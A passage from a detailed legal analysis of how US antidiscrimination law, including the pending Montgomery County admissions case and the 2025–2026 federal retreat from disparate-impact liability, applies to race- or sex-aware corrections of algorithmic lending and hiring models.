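The same accuracy argument failed in *Manhart* and *Craig*. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin judges did not have to reconcile their reasoning with those cases. They also ruled that a COMPAS score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The decision binds only Wisconsin's courts, and it would be weak support for using race, or for using sex in lending, where Regulation B forbids it.

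### Neutral criteria chosen with race in mind

The Constitution is more permissive when a public body changes the racial mix of the people it selects by changing criteria that apply to everybody. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a preference for veterans in state jobs, although more than 98% of the veterans were men. Legislators knew the preference would disadvantage women, but the Court held that it would violate the Constitution only if they had chosen it at least partly "because of" that effect, not merely "in spite of" it.

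The leading recent case on this distinction concerned Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology (TJ), a selective public school in Virginia. In 2020 the Fairfax County School Board abolished TJ's entrance exam. The board reserved places for each middle school in the area, equal to 1.5% of that school's eighth-grade pupils, and let everyone else compete for about 100 remaining places. Assessors considered grades, essays and circumstances such as poverty. They saw an identifying number for each applicant, but no name or race. Several board members had said publicly that they wanted more Black and Hispanic pupils.

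Asian American pupils received 54% of offers under the new policy, down from 65 to 75% in the previous five years. A group of parents, the Coalition for TJ, sued and won in the trial court. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, reversed the decision by two votes to one. It refused to compare the new results with the old ones, reasoning that this would turn the old racial mix into a quota. Asian Americans made up 49% of applicants and received 54% of offers, so in the majority's view the policy had not harmed them as a group.

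The Supreme Court refused to hear the parents' appeal. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2024) and called the Fourth Circuit's approach "patently incorrect and dangerous". He objected that the approach would let officials deliberately discriminate against a successful group as long as it remained more successful than the others.

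### The Montgomery County case

The Court has agreed to examine that approach in a dispute over four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Pupils enter a lottery for places if they score at or above the 85th percentile on the relevant test and meet other academic criteria, but the county calculates percentiles separately for schools with similar levels of poverty. Pupils in more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, therefore need higher scores, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). Roper and colleagues, the suing parents' lawyers, calculate that entering the mathematics and science lottery requires a score at the 93rd percentile countywide for pupils in the most affluent group of schools and at the 60th for those in the poorest.

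The lottery never uses an individual's race. In *Brief in Opposition*, Barley, Sagar and McKay (2026) argue for the school board that the county adopted the lottery because the pandemic had made an in-person exam impractical. They add that in the first year the Asian American share of selected pupils fell at two of the four schools and rose at the other two. The parents reply that the lottery continued an earlier policy aimed at racial balance.

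The lower courts dismissed the lawsuit before trial. In the Fourth Circuit's *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the judges considered themselves bound by the TJ decision, and the parents conceded that they could not meet its test. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear their appeal. According to the docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the Court will decide whether someone who challenges a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show an "aggregate disparate impact" on the targeted group, measured against that group's share of all applicants.

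The parents' main brief is due on 10 December 2026 and the school board's on 19 January 2027, after the Court granted an extension on 6 November. A ruling should come by the end of June, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions*.

Roper and colleagues present the appeals courts as divided on this point. The First Circuit joined the Fourth in a case from Boston, where a trial judge had found racial animus in three of the seven committee members who adopted the policy. The Second and Third Circuits let plaintiffs rely on harm to particular people. The Second Circuit did so in a case from New York City, even though the number of Asian American pupils admitted had risen in some years. Barley and colleagues respond that all four courts require proof of both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory effect, and differ only in what evidence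 they accept.

Each side's rule has an awkward consequence. Under the Fourth Circuit's test, a school board could set a racial target, reach it and offer its success as a defence. Somin (2026), a law professor whose wife was one of the lawyers for the TJ parents, objects in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* that officials could adopt a policy expressly to reduce one group's numbers and still win. But if any drop from the old figures were enough to prove harm, officials would find it hard to replace a policy that had worked badly for some groups. Supreme Court justices have also told public bodies for decades to try race-neutral methods before race-based ones.

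### What the answer could mean for a model

Suppose a city ran the loan scheme from the lending example, with white and Black applicants instead of men and women. The first blind model approves 80 white and 40 Black applicants. The city tests several blind models and switches to the one with the extra question about previous jobs, which approves 90 of each. The city's emails show that it wanted to narrow the gap. White applicants' share of approvals falls from 67% to 50%, which is also their share of applicants. A white applicant's claim fails at once under the Fourth Circuit's test. Under the Second Circuit's test, the applicant could still try to show that the switch harmed them personally.

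In this case, everyone the old model approved still gets a loan, so nobody loses one to a new borrower. School places are limited, so giving one to a new pupil takes it from another. The same would be true of a loan fund with a fixed budget. The ruling will therefore matter most where an agency uses a model to ration something.

A victory for the parents would settle only the question of harm. They would still have to prove a discriminatory purpose, and the Court did not agree to decide whether trying to help one group counts as a purpose to harm another. In the TJ case, the Fourth Circuit thought it does not. A developer's records would be good evidence for either side. The TJ board rejected the plans for which it had racial projections and adopted one for which it had none, but a developer who searches for a less discriminatory model has the group results of every candidate on file. If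 the models are equally accurate, the size of the racial gap may be the only reason for the final choice.

An agency can more easily defend a decision that it had another good reason to make. In *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), as Barley and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court found that challengers were unlikely to prove a racial motive for ending Haitians' protected immigration status. Officials had made derogatory remarks about Haitians, but the government had a strong explanation unrelated to race. By the same reasoning, a city could defend the model that includes the extra question by pointing out that it predicts repayment better.

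In *Callais*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted something close to a model search as evidence. People who challenge a voting map under the Voting Rights Act must now offer alternative maps that are drawn without race as a criterion and serve the state's legitimate aims equally well. If a computer produces many such maps with majority-Black districts, and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason, judges may infer a racial motive. Like a search among finished models, this procedure generates options without using race and counts the results by race afterwards. The Court did not decide whether an agency may choose its own model based on that count. The opinion also describes letting race play "any part" in government decisions as a departure from the usual constitutional rule. A challenger would surely quote that passage against a public agency that trained its model with data on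 race.

### The six uses under US law

No federal statute mentions training data or a network's internal activity, so the entries for those uses apply general rules to new facts. "Contested" means lawyers have serious arguments on both sides and no Supreme Court decision settles the question. The last column covers the private lender from the original example, where the attribute is sex.

| Use | Employment | Credit | Public decisions | The lending example |
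|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collecting or inferring | Generally accepted if kept from those who decide | Asking: barred for most consumer loans, but required for many home loans. Estimating: generally accepted | Generally accepted | The lender may estimate applicants' sex from their names but usually may not ask |
| 2. Measuring outcomes | Generally accepted | Generally accepted | Generally accepted | Counting 80 men and 40 women approved is allowed |
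| 3. Training | Contested | Contested | Contested, especially for race | A fairness penalty that leads to 200 approvals is contested |
| 4. Choosing between finished models | Contested. *Ricci* supports it before anyone is scored, but rescoring afterwards is barred without strong evidence of liability | Contested | Contested. The Montgomery County case may settle part of the dispute | Choosing the blind model that approves 90 men and 90 women is contested |
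| 5. Deciding on a person | Barred, apart from limited affirmative-action plans | Race and sex: barred outside special programmes. Age: partly accepted | Race: barred with rare exceptions. Sex: contested | The aware model and separate thresholds are barred |
| 6. Representing inside the model | Generally accepted if it changes no decision, otherwise barred | Generally accepted if it changes no decision, otherwise barred for race and sex | Generally accepted if it changes no decision. If it does: barred for race with rare exceptions, contested for sex | A language model may register that Maria is a woman but may not give her a different answer for it |

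## Is correcting a biased model itself disparate treatment?

No Supreme Court decision settles whether a developer may use race or sex to build a model that then applies one rule to everybody. Ho and Xiang expect judges to treat such corrections as "algorithmic affirmative action" and therefore as legally suspect. The reasoning behind that view has three premises:

1. Treating a person worse because of a protected attribute is disparate treatment.
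2. A developer who uses the attribute to correct a model makes some people's results worse because of it.
3. A good purpose is no defence.

If all three are true, a lender that trains its model with a fairness penalty discriminates against men unless some exception covers it.

### The argument that it is

In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, Bent (2020) imagines an employer that expects its hiring model to disfavour minority applicants and adds a race-aware constraint before using it. A rejected applicant then sues. Intent is usually hard to prove when a model makes the selection. If an employer tells a computer only to pick good employees, and it picks men because the past data favour them, nobody has decided to exclude women. But a person wrote the fairness constraint and knew that it concerned race, so the rule against disparate treatment may apply more easily to the correction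 than to the bias.

The third premise comes from *Ricci*, where the Supreme Court held that New Haven had acted because of race "however well intentioned or benevolent" its aim might have seemed. For the second premise, Bent describes a test of causation that nobody could run on a human interviewer. The applicant's lawyers obtain the program during the lawsuit, delete the constraint and run the model again. If the applicant would now get the job, the constraint caused the rejection.

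Under this test, the lending example has no victims if the lender has enough money for all 200 applicants, because the fairness penalty leads it to approve them all. Suppose instead that it can afford only 120 loans, the number the blind model approves, and that it sets the penalty so high that everyone scores 84%. It then has to draw lots, and on average 60 men and 60 women get loans. Without the penalty, the loans would have gone to the 80 men and 40 women with long employment records. On average, 32 of those men and 16 of those women are now denied a loan.

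The 16 women show that the test has a gap. The test proves that the penalty made 48 people lose their loans, but not that their own sex did, since every applicant had the same 60% chance. Title VII forbids refusing to hire someone "because of such individual's" race or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained causation under Title VII as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Here, changing an applicant's sex would not change the outcome. But *Ricci* weakens this defence too, because the Court found disparate treatment even though New Haven had discarded every candidate's results, whatever their race.

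### Whether anyone was entitled to the old model

In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the law professor Pauline Kim argues that most scholars have skipped the question of whether a correction discriminates at all. The second premise assumes that a correct model existed before the developer thought about race, and that the correction took something away from the people that model favoured. Kim replies that there is no such model, because developers choose what counts as success, which records to train on and what type of model to use. Chance also affects the results. In research she cites, removing one person's record from the training data could change somebody else's result, and this affected up to 7% of the data in some tests.

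Judges have accepted similar reasoning about ordinary procedures. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), the Eighth Circuit rejected the complaint of a man whose employer had advertised a post nationally to attract a more diverse field, because the only harm to him was more competition. In 2013 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by a white employee of Buffalo's police department who missed a promotion after the city changed its exam. The judges held that the change was not the kind of race-based action that *Ricci* condemned, even if the city partly wanted more racially balanced results. On Kim's reading, *Ricci* protects people who relied on an announced test, so it seldom covers applicants scored by a model.

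Kim defends some corrections but not others. She would let an employer drop supervisors' ratings that are lower for Black employees who are just as productive as others. She would also let developers change what a model predicts. One US health-care model used patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients used less care than white patients with the same needs, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. Predicting chronic illness instead made that gap much smaller. But she thinks that setting out to approve people from each group in proportion to its size probably breaks the law.

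Corrections made during training fall between these extremes. Kim finds them easier to defend if the developer can give a reason for each change, such as unreliable data, than if the aim is equal results regardless of anything else. In the lending example, her argument clearly supports adding the question about previous jobs, which helps separate borrowers who repay from those who don't among both men and women. It gives weaker support to the fairness penalty, which closes the gap without adding any information about who repays. Counting each woman three times looks like oversampling, which she accepts for underrepresented groups. But the example has as many women as men, so the lender's only reason for doing it would be to change the results.

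Bent agrees that an employer may abandon a biased model. But he objects that repairing it with data on race is different, because race then enters the calculation that decides who gets hired. The missing baseline is also less of an obstacle than it seems if the developer trained the model both with and without the constraint and kept both versions.

Another difficulty is that discrimination law protects job applicants even though nobody is entitled to a job. Suppose a lender had two equally accurate models and chose the one that was worse for women because it was worse for women. The lender could hardly defend that choice by saying that women had no claim to the other model. Kim would hold the lender liable because it meant to exclude women. But then liability depends on the lender's purpose rather than on anyone's entitlement, and the Court in *Ricci* refused to let a good purpose excuse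 race-based action. Kim's better answer is that removing an unfair obstacle does not harm anyone because of race, but this works only where people agree that the obstacle was unfair. That is easy to agree on for biased ratings and harder for an employment record that does predict repayment.

### Using race to interpret other traits

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends giving a model a person's race when it makes a prediction about them, which most developers assume the law forbids. She agrees that a court system may not label white defendants high-risk at a score of six and Black defendants only at eight. But if unstable housing predicted reoffending only for white defendants, she thinks a model that counted housing only for them would treat both groups alike in the sense that matters, because it would judge everyone only on relevant facts.

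Hellman relies on two situations in which courts have let the government classify people by race without applying strict scrutiny. In 2000 a federal trial court in Texas upheld the census question on race, distinguishing between collecting information and using it. The same year, the Second Circuit rejected an equal protection claim from Black residents of Oneonta, New York, whom the police had sought out after a crime victim described her attacker as a Black man. The police had relied on a generalization about witnesses, not about Black people. Hellman concludes that a racial classification is disparate treatment only if it affects people fairly directly and rests on a generalization about a racial group. She thinks using race to decide what housing signifies does neither.

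The aware model in the lending example works this way, since it treats a short record as a worse sign for men than for women. Hellman limits her argument to race and constitutional law, so it would apply to a city's loan program with white and Black applicants. It would not help the private lender, whom Regulation B bars from considering sex anyway.

The example also makes Hellman's distinction look weak. The blind model scores every short record at 75%. If the lender kept that model and set a threshold of 75% for women and 78% for men, it would approve the same 180 people as the aware model. If the groups were races, Hellman would allow the aware model and forbid the separate thresholds, although no applicant could tell the two systems apart. She could reply that the reasons differ, because the aware model approves more people from one group on evidence that they repay, while a lower threshold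 may accept worse risks. But that evidence is itself a statement about how members of a group behave, and relying on it immediately denies a loan to an applicant from the other group.

Congress has already ruled out this argument for employment tests. Bent imagines a city that finds its written exam predicts which white candidates will succeed as fire captains, while its field test predicts success for the other candidates. Weighting the two tests differently by race would be accurate, but the ban on race-norming would still forbid it. Hellman warns that the Supreme Court has not ruled on the census question or on descriptions of suspects, and that the case law may have no consistent principle behind it.

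### Offsetting discrimination that is already in the data

In a post for Partnership on AI, Xiang compares correcting a model to putting a thumb on the scale for the disadvantaged group. Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, looks for a way to tell when there was already a bias to correct. Checking a model's inputs is not enough, because a model can be biased without using protected attributes or close proxies. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed to shield housing-related models from disparate-impact claims if they left out both, which would have protected such biased models. It dropped the proposal in 2020. Since US statutes define discrimination by the words "because of", Xiang would have judges examine causes. Under this test, a correction would be lawful if it cancelled an effect of race that was already in the data, and unlawful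 if it added one.

Bent explains that one such technique begins with a diagram of causes. Suppose a law school predicts applicants' first-year grades from their college grades and admission test scores, and race has influenced both. The developer changes an applicant's race in the diagram, recalculates the college grades and test scores that would have followed, and checks that the prediction stays the same. In another version, the developer corrects only the causal routes they consider unfair.

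In the lending example, the answer would depend on why women have shorter employment records. If 40 of the 60 women with short records had been unlawfully dismissed for taking maternity leave, a correction that restored those 40 records would offset discrimination, because 80 women would otherwise have had long records, the same number as men. If the same 40 women had left work by choice, the case for a correction would be much weaker. The lender's figures would be the same in both cases. Bent makes this point about Amazon's recruiting model, whose data could not show whether few women applied because of their preferences or because of discrimination.

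Causal tests therefore need evidence from outside the lender's files, and two experts who draw different causal diagrams can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The tests also do not settle whose discrimination a lender may offset. In this case employers discriminated, and the Supreme Court does not let public bodies use race to remedy discrimination by society in general.

### Remedying one's own discrimination

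Ho and Xiang accept that limit and build on it. In the admissions cases, judges objected to giving race a fixed numerical weight, which is how most algorithms would have to use it. In government contracting, judges have allowed numerical remedies if a public body has evidence of its own past discrimination and the remedy is proportionate to that discrimination. Algorithms suit the proportionality requirement because a developer can state exactly how large an adjustment is and how it was calculated.

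Suppose the city's own staff had deliberately recorded a quarter of Black borrowers' repaid loans as defaults. Dividing Black applicants' predicted repayment rates by 0.75, as in the earlier example with women, would undo only that damage. The correction uses race to make decisions about individuals, which hardly any other argument would allow. A judge would still want to know why the city did not simply correct the files.

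Kim considers this route too narrow to be of much practical use. Unequal results alone do not prove that an agency discriminated on purpose, and proof of motive becomes harder to find over time. Agencies also have little reason to gather evidence that would expose them to lawsuits. And a new model may be biased because its developers chose poor data, even if the agency using it did nothing wrong in the past. Ho and Xiang may still be right about the law, but few agencies could meet their conditions.

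### Fairness constraints as affirmative action

For private employers, Bent first considers the *Ricci* exception, which covers those with strong evidence that they would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. He doubts that many have such evidence, because a model that predicts performance well probably serves a business need, and he assumes that a constrained model predicts less well. That assumption is weaker than it was in 2020, now that researchers have repeatedly found equally accurate models with smaller gaps between groups. But an employer that finds one among blind models can use it without adding a constraint.

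Bent suggests that a fairness constraint might be compared to a very fast search, in which the computer tries a neutral model, checks its results by race, rejects it if the gap is too large and moves on to the next. The comparison would make training (use 3) more like choosing between finished models (use 4), but he warns that it also makes the constraint look like a quota.

Bent's most hopeful argument is that a constraint could qualify as part of a valid affirmative-action plan under *Weber* and *Johnson*. He also argues that some constraints adopted by public bodies could survive strict scrutiny as remedies for past discrimination. Neither argument helps the private lender in the example, because it is not hiring staff and is not a public body.

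Kim objects that this approach concedes too much. If every correction counts as discrimination until an affirmative-action plan justifies it, employers have less reason to look for bias.

### After the 2023 admissions ruling

Xiang and Ho (2020), in *From Affirmative Action to Affirmative Algorithms*, warned that the Supreme Court was moving towards treating every policy that accounts for race as discriminatory. Kim, writing while the Harvard case was pending, thought the Court would more likely limit its decision to higher education. Both were partly right, because the holding concerns admissions, but the majority also wrote that "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it" and that race may never operate as a stereotype or a negative. That language most weakens arguments for using race in decisions about individuals. In the city's loan scheme, an applicant might lose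 a loan because short records are a worse sign in his racial group. He could argue that his race was used as a negative and that the generalization is a stereotype.

| Argument | Uses it would permit | Standing after the 2023 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Kim: nobody was entitled to the old model | 1, 2 and 4; 3 if the aim is not a fixed share for each group; 5 in a few cases | Survives for neutral redesign, which the Court did not address; doubtful for 5 |
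| Hellman: race may show what other traits signify | 1 to 4; 5 for interpreting traits but not for setting thresholds | Doubtful for 5 |
| Xiang: a correction may offset discrimination | Any use that passes a causal test | Survives as a way of measuring harm, but is not enough to justify a racial classification |
| Ho and Xiang: a public body may remedy its own discrimination | Any use, in proportion to the proven wrong | Survives, since this is one of the few reasons the Court still accepts |
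| Bent: affirmative-action law covers some constraints | 1 and 2; 3 under a valid plan | The employment decisions still bind lower courts; the constitutional argument survives only for specific, proven discrimination |

These arguments apply by analogy to editing a language model's internal representation of race (use 6). An edit resembles a decision based on race if it treats racial groups differently, and a correction made in training if it does not.

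Some judges would go further than the 2023 majority. In *Ricci*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that disparate-impact law puts a "racial thumb on the scales" because it pushes employers to make decisions based on racial results. He questioned whether the Constitution allows this. Justices Alito and Thomas object even to neutral admissions criteria if officials chose them for their racial effect. Federal officials have moved in the same direction. In July 2025 the Attorney General issued guidance telling organisations that receive federal money that neutral criteria are unlawful if they are meant to favour people by race or sex, and the Justice Department issued a further opinion in 2026.

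On this strict view, the lender could add the question about previous jobs to raise profit, but not to close the gap between men and women. If two lenders ran the same model on the same applicants, and one had added the question for profit and the other to close the gap, only the second would break the law.

Kim replies that a ban on all race-conscious action would rule out antidiscrimination law too, because Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in response to racial discrimination, and a judge who compensates a victim acts with race in mind. She cites a 2016 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to apply strict scrutiny to a contracting programme for disadvantaged business owners. Congress had racial discrimination in mind when it created the programme, but owners of any race could qualify by showing that they had personally suffered prejudice. The Montgomery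 County case may show whether the current Justices still accept that reasoning.

Scholars writing in 2026 disagree about whether existing law is adequate for AI. Banks, Charles, Overton and Wu take up questions from a closed conference at Stanford in March, attended by AI researchers, company representatives and civil rights lawyers. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026), they argue that AI may reinforce group inequalities in ways that current doctrine is poorly equipped to handle.

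*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Yunsieg Kim and Eisler, 2026) disputes the common view that algorithms make civil rights law harder to enforce. It points out that the reasons behind a human decision are often impossible to isolate, whereas a model's rules are specified and its results are reproducible. Those features would also help a man who sued over a fairness penalty, because his lawyers could rerun the lender's model without the penalty.

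## US law on unequal outcomes and its retreat since 2025

Disparate-treatment law gives firms reasons to keep race and sex out of their models, while disparate-impact law, which applies even without intent to discriminate, gives them a reason to check how the models affect each group. Since April 2025, federal agencies have been abandoning disparate-impact liability, arguing that it pushes firms to make the racial decisions that the rest of the law forbids. But Congress has not changed the statutes, and people can still sue under most of them.

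### The three steps of a claim

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for some jobs. Both requirements kept out more Black applicants than white ones, and neither was closely related to job performance. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that good intentions were no defence, because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

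The Court made such claims harder in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were not white and most of the other workers were. It held that these figures alone proved nothing and that the workers had to identify the particular practice that caused the gap. It also made them prove that the employer's justification was inadequate. Congress reversed the second ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the first, and it wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. A claim now has three steps:

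1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

The lending example becomes a hiring case if "repays" means "does the job well". At the first step, a rejected woman would point out that the blind model selects 40% of women and 80% of men. Since 1978 federal agencies have used a rule of thumb for such figures, the four-fifths guideline. If a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of a disparate impact. Here the ratio is

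40% / 80% = 0.5.

An employer that selected 80 of the men would need to select at least 64 of the women to meet the four-fifths guideline. The guideline covers employment, so it does not apply to the lender and is only an illustration here.

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. If the model had selected four of five men and two of five women, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the gap could easily be luck. Courts therefore also ask how many standard deviations separate the result from equal treatment, and they become suspicious at two or three. With 100 men and 100 women the figure is

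(0.8 − 0.4) / √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 5.8,

where 0.6 is the selection rate for everyone together. With five of each it is about 1.3.

At the second step, the employer would answer that 90% of people with long employment records do the job well, compared with 75% of those with short ones. At the third, the woman could propose the blind model with the extra question about previous jobs, which selects 90 men and 90 women and predicts performance better. Her expert would need data on sex to count how many men and women that model selects, and the employer's expert would need the same data to challenge her.

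The first step is harder with a machine-learning model because hundreds of variables may contribute to a gap. But under the 1991 Act, the court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if a worker shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

Title VII makes employers liable for refusing an alternative but does not explicitly require them to search for one. The word "refuses" suggests that the employer must have known about the alternative, which gives a cautious employer some reason not to look. This helps explain why Black and colleagues want the law to require a search. Lenders were under a similar rule until July 2026. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's practice with unequal effects could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means.

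### The order and the change in credit law

President Trump began the retreat on 23 April 2025 with Executive Order 14281. It set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible in all contexts and told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include it. The order argues that the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ, so businesses have to balance their results by race to avoid crippling lawsuits. The laws themselves remain in force, because a president cannot repeal a statute. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules for organisations that receive federal money.

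Credit law changed next. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule amending Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. It removed the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

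The bureau bases its legal argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims because part of its text addresses the consequences of an action as well as the reason for it. The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes, with no comparable phrase about consequences. Some courts have nevertheless allowed disparate-impact claims under it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Opponents have sued over the new rule. Since 2024 judges have had to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's reading, so the bureau's view is not final.

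The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes. The lender in the example might have used one to offer better terms to women with short employment records. Under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. The new restrictions apply to for-profit lenders (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). On 25 August seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged such programmes (NCUA, 2026). For-profit lenders have therefore lost the clearest lawful way to use race or sex in decisions about individual applicants.

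### The Office of Legal Counsel's argument

The most ambitious step concerns employment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, asked the Justice Department whether its disparate-impact rules were constitutional. The answer came on 9 June 2026 in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office advises the executive branch on the law, and it concluded that the EEOC's rules were unconstitutional. Its argument runs:

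1. Almost every job requirement affects some protected group more than others.
2. Employers who can be liable for unequal effects alone will make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits.
3. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and also to pressure others into doing so.
4. Therefore Title VII may impose liability only where unequal effects reveal probable intentional discrimination.

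The second premise is about how employers behave, and the Office's main example is *Ricci*, in which New Haven discarded its exam results. One city's conduct shows that employers can respond to the pressure this way, but not that they usually do. The finance firms that Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed were not choosing staff, but they usually responded by comparing neutral models, which is far from using a quota.

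The Office relies heavily on the Supreme Court's 2026 voting-rights decisions for its conclusion. In *Callais*, the Court "updated" its test under the Voting Rights Act so that a state is liable only if the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office would update *Griggs* in the same way, and a post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, interprets the opinion as a call for the Court to do so. The Office also quotes *Allen v. Milligan*, decided a week before the opinion, on the tension between such claims and "our colorblind Constitution". The Court was writing about voting, so the Office added "disparate-impact" and "Title VII" to the quotation in brackets.

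*Griggs* itself is an obstacle to the Office's position, since Duke Power lost even though the courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that the risk of intentional discrimination was obvious, because the company had rigidly segregated its jobs and had introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but it does not explain why the Court wrote that the absence of discriminatory intent could not save such requirements, or why Congress put disparate impact into the statute twenty years later.

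The Office says that Title VII is constitutional only with three limits on disparate-impact claims. First, an employer only has to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job related. Second, the worker must show from the start of the lawsuit that the particular practice caused the gap. Third, the worker must prove that an alternative with a smaller gap would work just as well, including on cost, and the employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

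The requirement to show causation from the start would hurt people rejected by a model. An applicant knows her own result but not how many men and women the model selected, and she usually needs the lawsuit to get that information from the employer. The other two limits would make it hard for her to win even with that information. In the hiring version of the example, the employment record predicts performance, so the employer would pass the second step easily. A model trained with a fairness penalty could not count as an alternative, because it predicts less well. The extra question could count, but the employer might object to the cost of checking people's answers.

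Even under these limits, an employer that refused a free and equally accurate alternative could be liable, because the refusal would suggest that it wanted the gap. But the Office also writes that neutral actions meant to alter racial balance are intentional discrimination against the group they disadvantage. It does not explain what an employer should do when the only known difference between two equally accurate models is the size of the racial gap. Rejecting the model with the smaller gap provides evidence of discrimination against one group, but adopting it because of the smaller gap may discriminate against the other.

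It also words its statement about neutral actions more strongly than its sources justify. It cites *Callais* and Justice Alito's dissent in the Thomas Jefferson High School case, but the Supreme Court has not yet ruled on a similar admissions policy in the Montgomery County case.

### The replies, and whom the opinion binds

Pauline Kim, who defended some race-aware corrections in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, and fellow law professor Olatunde Johnson responded to the Office in November 2026. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the Office misdescribes how the doctrine works. They say that Title VII does not require employers to hire in proportion to any group's share of the population, and that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also argue that both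 the Commerce Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment gave Congress the power to pass the 1991 provision.

The hiring example supports their first point. A ratio of 0.5 is only enough to begin a case, and an employer with a good reason for using its model can keep using it despite the gap. The Office could answer that employers also fear the cost of defending themselves, and that many will change their results to avoid a lawsuit. That may be right, but Congress could reduce litigation costs without limiting liability to intentional discrimination.

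Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies also replied. They criticise the Office for relying on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other Justice joined, while neglecting how the majority reconciled the two kinds of liability. They also reject the presumption that selection procedures are job related. The statute supports this second objection, because the 1991 Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" job relatedness and defines that word to include the burden of persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favour would return much of that burden to the worker, as *Wards Cove* had done before Congress overruled it.

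The opinion does not bind judges. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII and advises employers to still assess their practices under existing law. It also excludes age discrimination, because age, unlike race, is not a suspect classification under the Constitution.

The EEOC has acted on it, however. On 29 June the agency rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. The four-fifths guideline is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which tell employers how to prove that a test with unequal results is valid. The Office objects that an employer must document between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on the kind of proof. In October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact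 Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC noted that its action would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

### The Federal Trade Commission's step

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, followed on 7 August. It committed to bringing no more disparate-impact cases of any kind in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. It had brought them under the credit statute and, since 2022, under its general power to stop unfair business practices. The Commission now argues that neither law authorises them. It cites a second Office of Legal Counsel opinion, dated 12 June, which reaches the same conclusion about the credit statute as the consumer bureau.

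The argument about unfair practices is fairly strong. The 1938 law that gave the FTC this power names no protected groups and does not mention discrimination, and the earlier cases against car dealers ended in settlements, so no court tested the theory. The Commission's practical objections are less convincing. It complains that a company may lack the statistical tools to find out that it has caused a disparate impact, but better tools would also solve that problem.

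The FTC will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending, but in a press release it called analysing outcomes by race "pernicious". That objection applies to measurement (use 2), which most lawyers regard as lawful. The Office of Legal Counsel is more careful and accepts that statistics may help to prove intentional discrimination. For example, an investigator who suspected a lender of using postcodes to exclude Black applicants would want to know how many Black applicants it had refused.

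### Claims that remain

| Decision | Basis for a disparate-impact claim | Federal enforcement | Private lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
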